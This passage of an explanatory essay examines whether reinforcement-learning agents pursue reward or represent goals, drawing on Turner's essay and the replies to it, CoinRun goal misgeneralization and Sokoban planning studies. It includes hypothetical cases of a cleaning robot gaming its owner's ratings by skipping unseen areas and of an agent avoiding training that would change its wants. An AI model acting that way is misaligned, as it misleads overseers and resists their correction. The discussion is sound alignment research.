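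Discounting rewards the agent for lowering its drive sooner. Suppose the pigeon drinks for one minute, which earns 20, and feeds for another, which earns 19. If a reward in the second minute counts for only 90% of its value, drinking first earns 20 + 17.1 = 37.1 and feeding first earns 19 + 18 = 37. More generally, write D₀ for the drive at the start, D₁ for the drive after one step and so on, and γ for the discount factor. If the agent goes on indefinitely, the discounted total is

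D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change D₀, so it collects the most reward by keeping the later drives low.

This kind of learning can produce behavior that the simple rule cannot. In one experiment, animals received alcohol after a distinctive cue, and their body temperature fell. Over eight days, the fall disappeared. When the cue then came without alcohol, their temperature rose above normal, so they had learned to warm up in advance. An animal that only did whatever lowered its costs fastest would not warm up at the cue, because its temperature would still be ideal. A simulated agent trained on falls in drive learned to warm up then, because doing so had led to smaller deviations later. A model-free learner could learn this using only stored values, so an animal can prepare for a deficit without representing it.

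The reward signal can also differ from the real change in the animal's condition, which leaves a small gap between the animal's goal function and its cost function. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain estimates how much food or water will help from its taste and feel, before the body absorbs it. In one experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach, even though both routes satisfied their thirst equally well. Saccharin is rewarding even though it has no calories, presumably because its sweetness leads the brain to overestimate how much it will help.

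*Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) applies the theory to artificial agents and mentions that researchers have also used it to model cocaine addiction. But a drive function that fits an animal's behavior does not show that the animal stores its ideal state. Keramati and Gutkin point out that any system that merely settles at some level can be described as minimizing a drive that is lowest there. This description also fits the lake whose level stays steady.

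### Choosing without a reward signal

McFarland and Bösser's robot uses its goal function every time it chooses what to do. If an engineer deleted the function's weights, the robot would have no basis for preferring the dishes to the floors. DQN, by contrast, needed the score only to learn. Engineers sometimes freeze such a system once it plays well enough. It then chooses its moves from the screen alone, so disconnecting the score would not change how it plays.

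Some trained agents are more like the robot. Butlin describes the R-Max algorithm, which learns one table of the states that each action leads to and another of the reward to expect in each state. It looks a fixed number of steps ahead and takes the first action in the sequence with the highest expected reward. Changing an entry in its reward table could change its next action, even if it never received another reward.

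Training with reward could therefore produce all of an agent's behavior even if the agent never refers to reward when it acts. Whether an agent refers to reward depends on what training has produced inside it, and AI researchers disagree about what to expect.

### Does a trained agent pursue reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner (2022) argues that agents trained by reinforcement learning will generally not pursue reward for its own sake. He calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward.

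Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to do that, such as a tendency to reach for trash when it sees some. Later the robot learns what the button does. Turner asks why the robot would then press the button, since no past reward has strengthened a thought about getting rewards. A robot that cared about putting trash away would even have a reason not to press it, because doing so would strengthen the tendency to press it and the robot would end up putting away less trash.

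Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward as strongly as it selects for getting reward. If a robot gets a reward only for reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing in the room, training also favors robots that head for red things. Similarly, natural selection favored fitness without producing animals that aim at fitness, which is how McFarland's cost function and goal function come to differ.

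There are mathematical proofs that some learning algorithms eventually find the most rewarding policy, but Turner thinks the proofs' conditions don't hold in the real world. A robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself. In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, an agent started 30 units from its ideal state and stayed within 40 units of it for a million steps, because it had learned early that moving away was punishing. Staying close helps such an agent survive, but it would never discover a huge reward 100 units away.

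The researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in the comments on the essay. He expects that an agent that understands the world well will tend to get more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so training will favor the first approach. He thinks limited exploration would prevent this only if the reward matched the task perfectly. Lukas Finnveden added that small mismatches can matter if they occur everywhere. When people rate an agent's work, the agent can almost always get a slightly better rating by working out what they will rate highest.

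Suppose a robot gets one point for every room that looks clean to its owner. Cleaning a room takes six minutes, including one under the sofa, where the owner never looks. A robot that does the whole job earns 10 points an hour, while one that skips the sofas earns 12. Training will favor skipping the sofas, as Christiano and Finnveden would expect. But the robot that skips them might just have learned to clean the floor visible from the door, without representing points or ratings, which would fit Turner's view.

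The case for reward as the agent's goal grows stronger as the tasks become more varied. If the same agent also cooks, writes letters and looks after the garden, it needs a separate shortcut for each owner's blind spots, whereas "do what will get a high rating" covers all of them. For similar reasons, a represented goal was the simpler explanation for a robot that could reach its dock from any room. Turner acknowledges that broad training could strengthen thoughts about reward across many tasks, but notes that it strengthens the rewarded activities just as much.

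Steve Byrnes defended a weaker version of Turner's claim, that an agent will not *necessarily* try to maximize reward. In early training, doing the task brings reward, so the agent might come to want to do the task, to get reward, or both. If it comes to want to do the task and understands its own training, it may avoid experiences that would change what it wants. Byrnes also noted that training can include pressures besides reward, and these might favor a policy that gets slightly less reward.

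Turner later specified that his essay concerns only model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly. In *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern argues that reward is the target for a broad range of other algorithms. R-Max, for example, explicitly chooses actions by their predicted reward. Even a model-free method might train a network that has learned to plan internally, so the name of the training algorithm is not enough to determine what the agent does.

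Language models raise another difficulty, which Turner's essay mentions but does not analyze. Reinforcement learning may strengthen thoughts about reward that they already have, because they are trained before that on a great deal of text about reward. Turner has since said that this makes him less skeptical that training could produce a reward optimizer, although he still does not expect ordinary training to do so.

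### Goals that come from an agent's history

Butlin argues that whether a trained system has goals depends on how it came to behave as it does. A part of an animal or machine has a *function* if selection or learning preserved it because of what it does. The heart's function is to pump blood, but the heart isn't an agent and has no goals. A *goal* belongs to a whole system, which must produce its outputs because of what they make possible later.

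AlexNet fails this test. During training it labels an image, receives the correct label and adjusts its connections. Its answer has no effect on which image comes next, so it cannot learn to give one answer for the sake of a later one. DQN's moves do affect what it sees next, and its learning algorithm takes this into account. After each move, it adjusts the value of the move by an amount that depends on

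R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the immediate reward, Q(s, a) is the stored value of the move it has just made, and Q(s′, a′) is the stored value of the best move it can make next.

Suppose a household robot learns in this way. It gets no reward for opening a cupboard and a reward of 10 for putting a plate inside. All its stored values start at 0, γ is 0.9, and, for simplicity, the robot corrects each value by the full amount. The first time, the value of opening the cupboard stays at 0, and the value of putting the plate inside rises to 10. The second time, the value of opening the cupboard rises to 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The robot now opens the cupboard because of what doing so led to in the past, although it may have no representation of a plate inside.

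Butlin would say that this robot has a goal, and McFarland would not call it goal-directed. Butlin makes clear that he is not trying to capture the difference between goal-directed and habitual behavior. The two ways of classifying systems give quite different results:

| System | Chooses by a represented outcome? | Has goals on Butlin's account? |
|---|---|---|
| House-cleaning robot with fixed weights | no | no |
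| Planner whose programmer supplied its model | yes | no |
| DQN, while learning or frozen | not necessarily | yes |
| R-Max | yes | yes |
| Network trained to copy DQN's moves | not necessarily | no |

The last row is the hardest to accept. The copy could make the same move as DQN on every screen, but it was trained by comparing its answers with DQN's, without regard to what the moves led to. Butlin denies that it has goals on the basis of that history alone. On similar grounds, he denies goals to language models that have learned only to predict the next word, though engineers often train them further with reinforcement learning. Knowing what each network represents now would be more useful for predicting what it will do when circumstances change than knowing how it was trained.

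On Butlin's account, we can also say that DQN has the goal of getting more reward, since its moves persist because they contributed to reward. Turner could accept this and still deny that DQN values reward.

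## Evidence of goals inside reward-trained agents

We can't tell what an agent's network represents when it acts just from knowing what reward it received in training. To find out, researchers can change the situation after training, as psychologists did with rats, so that a represented outcome and a learned rule might lead to different behavior. They can also read every number in the network, change some of them and see what the agent does next, which is far harder to do with a rat.

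### Running past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 points for getting the coin, and the agents learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

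Langosco and colleagues call it *goal misgeneralization* when an agent remains competent in a new environment but earns little reward, apparently because it pursues something other than what its designers rewarded.

Such an agent might represent the end of the level as the place to reach, in which case it has a goal, but the wrong one. Or it might represent no destination and have learned only to go right when the way is clear and to jump when it isn't. Either agent would collect every coin in training and run past a coin in the middle of a level. The result shows that the agent did not learn to pursue the coin, but not whether it is goal-directed in the strict sense.

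Langosco and colleagues define an agent's "behavioral objective" as the reward it appears to optimize. They acknowledge that different objectives could explain the same behavior, such as moving right or heading for a tall wall that faces left. Their further experiments supported moving right over reaching the wall as the explanation. This fits somewhat better with an agent that represents no destination, because an agent can keep moving right without representing a place to stop.

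An agent may also collect the coin without pursuing it. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the levels where the coin was placed randomly, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. This small difference might come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The trained agent also kept moving to the right past coins.

Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in other games. In one, agents earned reward for opening chests, and opening each chest used up a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed this ratio, the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. It looks as though the agents had come to pursue keys as an end rather than as a means of opening chests. However, stored values could produce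 the same behavior, as they did in the household robot that learned to open a cupboard.

More varied training largely prevents these failures. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels helped a great deal. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could handle coins anywhere in the level.

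If the coin is away from the end in only 1 training level out of 1,000, training may not correct an agent that always runs right. The agent loses at most 10 points on that level, or 0.01 points per level on average, so training that maximizes the average score hardly changes its behavior. But its *regret* on that level, the gap between the best possible score and its own, can be the full 10 points. A method that minimizes the largest regret would concentrate on that level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralization can persist when training approximately maximizes the average score, but not when it approximately minimizes the largest expected regret. In the paper's grid-world experiments, current regret-based methods were more robust than standard training, although they did not always find the policy with the lowest worst-case regret.

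Even an agent that collects the coin wherever it lies could be following a simple rule, such as moving toward anything on the screen that looks like a coin. Neither success nor failure in new levels shows what the agent represents.

### Choices between unfamiliar objects

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular shape and color, such as a red cross. Twelve agents learned to reach one object, and another 96 learned to reach one and then a second. Each agent then faced mazes containing two objects, some with colors or shapes that it had never seen. The 24 objects made 276 possible pairs, and each agent was tested 100 times on every pair.

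They tested whether an agent's choices fit a single score for each object, with the chance of reaching A before B depending only on the difference between their scores:

P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If a red cross scores 2, a blue cross 1 and a black ring 0, the agent should choose the red cross over the blue one 73% of the time, and the blue cross over the black ring just as often. It should choose the red cross over the black ring 88% of the time. The first two percentages determine the third, so inconsistent choices would refute the model. Brown and Young calculated the scores from three quarters of the data. In 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often, although training had not required the agents to be consistent about such choices.

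Shape generally mattered more to these agents than color, but color mattered more in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes. An agent that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it went to the gem 89% of the time. What an agent learns from its reward therefore depends on the details of its network and training.

Agents trained on one object and then another continued to value features of the first, even when those features no longer brought reward. If both objects were crosses, the agent came to value crosses more, and it learned to value the second object's color much less than it otherwise would have. Reversing the order of training could considerably change the agent's final preferences. Brown and Young could predict agents' preferences from their training history using a model with only a few variables.

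McFarland would call this a goal function inferred from choices, and a good one, because it predicts new choices. But it doesn't show that the network stores a score for each object or represents reaching an object as a goal. A network that simply responded more strongly to crosses than to rings could make the same choices.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid until each is on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned to play with four boxes on an 8-by-8 grid. Its designers gave it memory but no model of the game, and it runs its three layers three times before each move.

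Bush and colleagues guessed that if the network planned ahead, it would represent, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. They looked for these directions with *linear probes*, simple classifiers that learn to predict something from a network's activity. Each probe took 32 numbers for one square as input and predicted up, down, left, right or never.

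These probes did much better than similar probes that read the board itself, so they were not merely computing the answers from the positions of the boxes. Together, the probes' predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, the predictions became more accurate, so the network was improving its plan while nothing on the board changed.

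A network may contain information that an outsider can decode but that plays no part in its behavior, a point Albantakis makes in *A Tale of Two Animats* (2017) about small networks produced by simulated evolution. To test whether the agent used the plan they had decoded, Bush and colleagues altered it. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. At squares along the short route, they added the pattern of activity that their probes associated with "never". At the start of the long route, they added the pattern for the direction it led in. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they also tried adding random patterns of similar strength.

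| Layer altered | Player's route: probe pattern | Player's route: random pattern | Box's route: probe pattern | Box's route: random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Each percentage is an average over five sets of patterns, based on 200 levels made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. Most of the results for random patterns varied greatly between sets, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain. But the probe patterns worked consistently, which is strong evidence that the represented route helps determine what the agent does.

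These interventions changed how the agent got the boxes to the targets, but not where the boxes ended up. They show that the network represents the steps of a plan, but leave some doubt about whether it represents the outcome.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied how a network with the same design makes plans. They found that certain channels, each a grid of numbers matching the board, represent directions, and that high activity at a square means a box there will move in that channel's direction. When they erased what 59 of these channels had stored from the previous step, the proportion of levels the network solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the 37 other channels reduced it by only 10.5%. The number of channels erased does not fully explain the difference, because erasing a random 37 of the 59 reduced it by 41.3%.

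A plan starts as activity beside the boxes and the targets. It spreads forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until the two parts meet. Walls produce negative activity, which spreads back along a blocked route and erases it. At the square where two equally good routes diverge, the channels for their directions suppress each other until one dominates. Marshall and colleagues' simulated animal chose between food and water in a similar way.

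The part of the plan that grows backward is the best evidence of a represented goal. It starts from a target, represents pushes that would bring a box there, and influences moves the agent makes long before those pushes. A vacuum cleaner that turns toward a lamp has nothing like this. The network seems goal-directed in the strict sense while it solves a puzzle. It meets McFarland's conditions for an explicit representation more clearly than a rat does, because researchers can identify the channels that carry the information and the parts of the network that use it.

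The network's values differ from its reward function. In training, the network lost 0.1 points for every step, so a longer route earned less reward. But the activity that represents a route does not get weaker as the route gets longer. The network usually takes the shorter route because that one connects a box to a target first, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take the longer one. A cost function fitted to the network's ordinary choices would include a cost per step. It would describe the behavior well but would be wrong about the mechanism.

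Taufeeque and colleagues regard the network as a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. The evidence is less complete by Heyes and Dickinson's standard, because although the network represents what pushes will lead to, the attraction of a target seems to be built into its connections. A devaluation test like the ones for rats would require a network that had learned to use two kinds of target and could find out, without more practice pushing boxes, that one kind had become worthless.

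Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main mechanisms in four more networks of this design. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game and in a different type of network, but they do not claim that reward-trained agents plan in general.

### Why a world model is not a goal

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, its policy must contain a *world model*. They use the term for an approximate record of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

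They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent has at least two actions, can observe the environment's full state, and receives its goal as an input, such as "go to the kitchen, then to the dock". The *depth* of a goal is the number of steps the agent must complete in order. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, where δ is its permitted failure rate.

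The proof shows how to infer an agent's model from its choices between goals. Suppose a door opens on 80% of pushes, and a robot's first move commits it to one of two goals for the next ten pushes: the door opens at least eight times, or it opens fewer than eight times. The first goal has a 68% chance of success, so a good robot chooses it. If the threshold is nine instead, "at least nine" has only a 38% chance, so the robot chooses "fewer than nine". An engineer who sees the robot switch goals when the threshold rises from eight to nine can conclude that the door opens on about 80% of pushes, even if she knows nothing else about the door.

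For a true probability P, the error in the recovered estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If the robot's failure rate is 10%, the estimate for the door is within about 8 percentage points when n is 51 and within about 3 when n is 501. Agents that can achieve longer sequences of goals must therefore have more accurate models. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions, but the average error still fell as they learned to achieve longer sequences.

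Richens and colleagues also proved that the result does not hold for agents that pursue only the immediate outcome of their next action. Such an agent can choose optimally without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. The pigeon at the pond is a similar case.

A model of the door would be equally useful to a robot meant to open it and one meant to keep it shut. The model is information about what leads to what, so it is relevant to Heyes and Dickinson's belief criterion but not to their desire criterion. The theorem also can't show where an agent's goals come from, since it assumes that somebody supplies them. It therefore does not apply to the CoinRun agent, which receives no goal as an input.

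Richens and colleagues also say they have not shown that the agent uses its model to plan. For example, the robot that finds its dock in a ten-room house by following 90 separate rules has no map, but an engineer could work out much of the floor plan from those rules. On Lanz and McFarland's account, the recovered model may therefore not be a representation, just as tree rings are not.

The theorem still weakens the argument that a cost-based agent needs less machinery. Any agent that can achieve many different long sequences of goals needs information about the consequences of its actions, whether its designers describe it in terms of costs or goals.

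### The dispute over measurement

Rohin Shah, lead author of the 2022 paper on goal misgeneralization, has pointed out that any behavior maximizes some utility function, just as some cost function fits almost anything an animal does. Richens and colleagues note that a utility function may fit even an agent that acts at random. A measure of goal-directedness therefore has to test more than whether some utility function fits the agent's behavior.

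Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, examine a measure that Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed. A researcher specifies a utility function, such as one that gives a simulated mouse credit for reaching some cheese, then measures how well she can predict the mouse's moves by assuming it is trying to maximize that function. The score is lowest if the mouse moves at random and highest if each move is the single best one available. Specifying the function in advance avoids the problem that Shah described, but a high score still shows only that the behavior fits the goal.

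Rajcic and Søgaard object that the measure can fail to distinguish a lack of effort from a lack of opportunity or ability. If there is no cheese in the maze, searching for it looks the same as wandering about. One possible remedy they mention, from Tom Everitt and colleagues, is to measure an agent's capabilities and then how far it uses them for the task. They add that when two mice compete, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable.

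More broadly, they object that goals have no definite level of detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may be pursuing that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and these goals usually predict the same behavior.

Experiments can often distinguish between the goals that researchers care about. If an agent has learned to reach red crosses, researchers can offer it a blue cross and a red ring to see whether it is pursuing the color or the shape, as Brown and Young did with similar pairs. Psychologists can likewise test whether a rat is working for pellets in particular or for any food. No finite set of tests will distinguish every possible goal, but most scientific hypotheses have the same limitation.

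Rajcic and Søgaard also criticize attempts to detect goals by examining a network's internals. Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera had trained classifiers to recognize goal-directed networks by their activity. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that the same goal can take very different forms in different networks. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, but the classifier did no better than chance.

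This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will build a universal goal detector, but it is a much weaker objection to the Sokoban studies, because researchers may still be able to find the form a goal takes in a particular network. Rajcic and Søgaard's networks only sorted data points into categories, and their classifier read weights from many different networks. Bush and colleagues read the activity of one agent as it played, then changed that activity to test whether the agent would behave as they predicted.

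Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because every measurement partly reflects the researcher's model of agents and goals. They recommend putting AI systems in realistic simulations and observing what they do. This is a sensible way to find out whether a system is safe to use, but it would not show whether an agent has a represented goal, because agents with and without one can behave alike.

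### Combining goals

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) suggest a different way to tell goals from other inner states. They describe goals as representations that control rational behavior and can combine with one another and with knowledge about the world. Someone who wants to run a marathon and avoid injury can combine the two goals, and will train more gradually. If she then learns that stretching prevents injury, she will start to stretch. The devaluation test also relies on goals being able to combine in this way.

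Combining goals is different from combining the behavior that each goal produces. Abel and Ho give the example of a rat that sometimes wants a big piece of cheese and a small blue one, and at other times wants the big piece and a small pink one. Suppose the blue cheese is to the left, the pink cheese is to the right and the big cheese is straight ahead:

| Value of going | left | straight ahead | right |
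|---|---|---|---|
| Wants big and blue | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Wants big and pink | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| Average | 7.5 | 8 | 7.5 |

Suppose the rat now wants all three pieces. If it averages its stored values, it will go straight ahead and miss both small ones, but if it combines the goals themselves, it can work out a route that collects all three. Researchers could give a trained agent the same kind of choice. Bush and colleagues report something close to this. Their network could form plans on boards with more boxes and targets than it was trained on, and on boards where walls appeared or disappeared.

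Abel and Ho also distinguish the form of a goal from its meaning. In reinforcement learning, a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Rewards get their meaning from the preferences between policies that their sums produce, so two reward functions with different numbers can express the same preferences. The pigeon's weights were similar, because doubling both did not change its behavior.

Some preferences cannot be expressed by the usual kind of reward function, which depends only on the agent's present situation. Suppose a robot passes two junctions, and its owner wants it to turn left at both or right at both. Let the rewards for left and right be a and b at the first junction, and c and d at the second. The acceptable routes earn a + c and b + d, and the unacceptable ones earn a + d and b + c. Both pairs total a + b + c + d, so the two acceptable routes cannot both earn more than the two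 unacceptable ones.

This is consistent with Shah's point. A robot that always turned left would still maximize a simple reward function that rewards left turns. But if the robot were equally willing to turn right twice, that function would misdescribe its preference. To express the full preference, the reward would have to depend on the robot's earlier turn as well as its present one. A cost function that adds up separate costs from moment to moment has the same limitation, even if it fits everything the agent has done so far.

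### Which account fits which agents

The cost-based description works best for Brown and Young's agents, whose choices between hundreds of pairs of objects fit a single scale of value. It can also explain the behavior of the CoinRun agent and the agents that hoarded keys, since learned rules or stored values could produce that behavior. Researchers may still find that one of these networks represents a destination, but there is no particular reason to expect this from the agents' behavior.

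The Sokoban studies favor represented goals as an explanation of the agent's behavior, because altering the route represented inside the network changes what the agent does. McFarland was still right that a system can settle conflicts without giving any option absolute priority, since the routes compete until one suppresses the others. In the network, though, the competing options are plans for reaching an outcome, which adds to his account.

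The world-model theorem does not favor either account, because an agent can use predictions either to reduce a cost or to pursue a goal. It does suggest looking for represented goals in agents that can carry out many long tasks, since they have the information they would need to plan. The Sokoban networks are small and play a single game, and Taufeeque and colleagues consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents that appear to reason are internally optimizing a goal.
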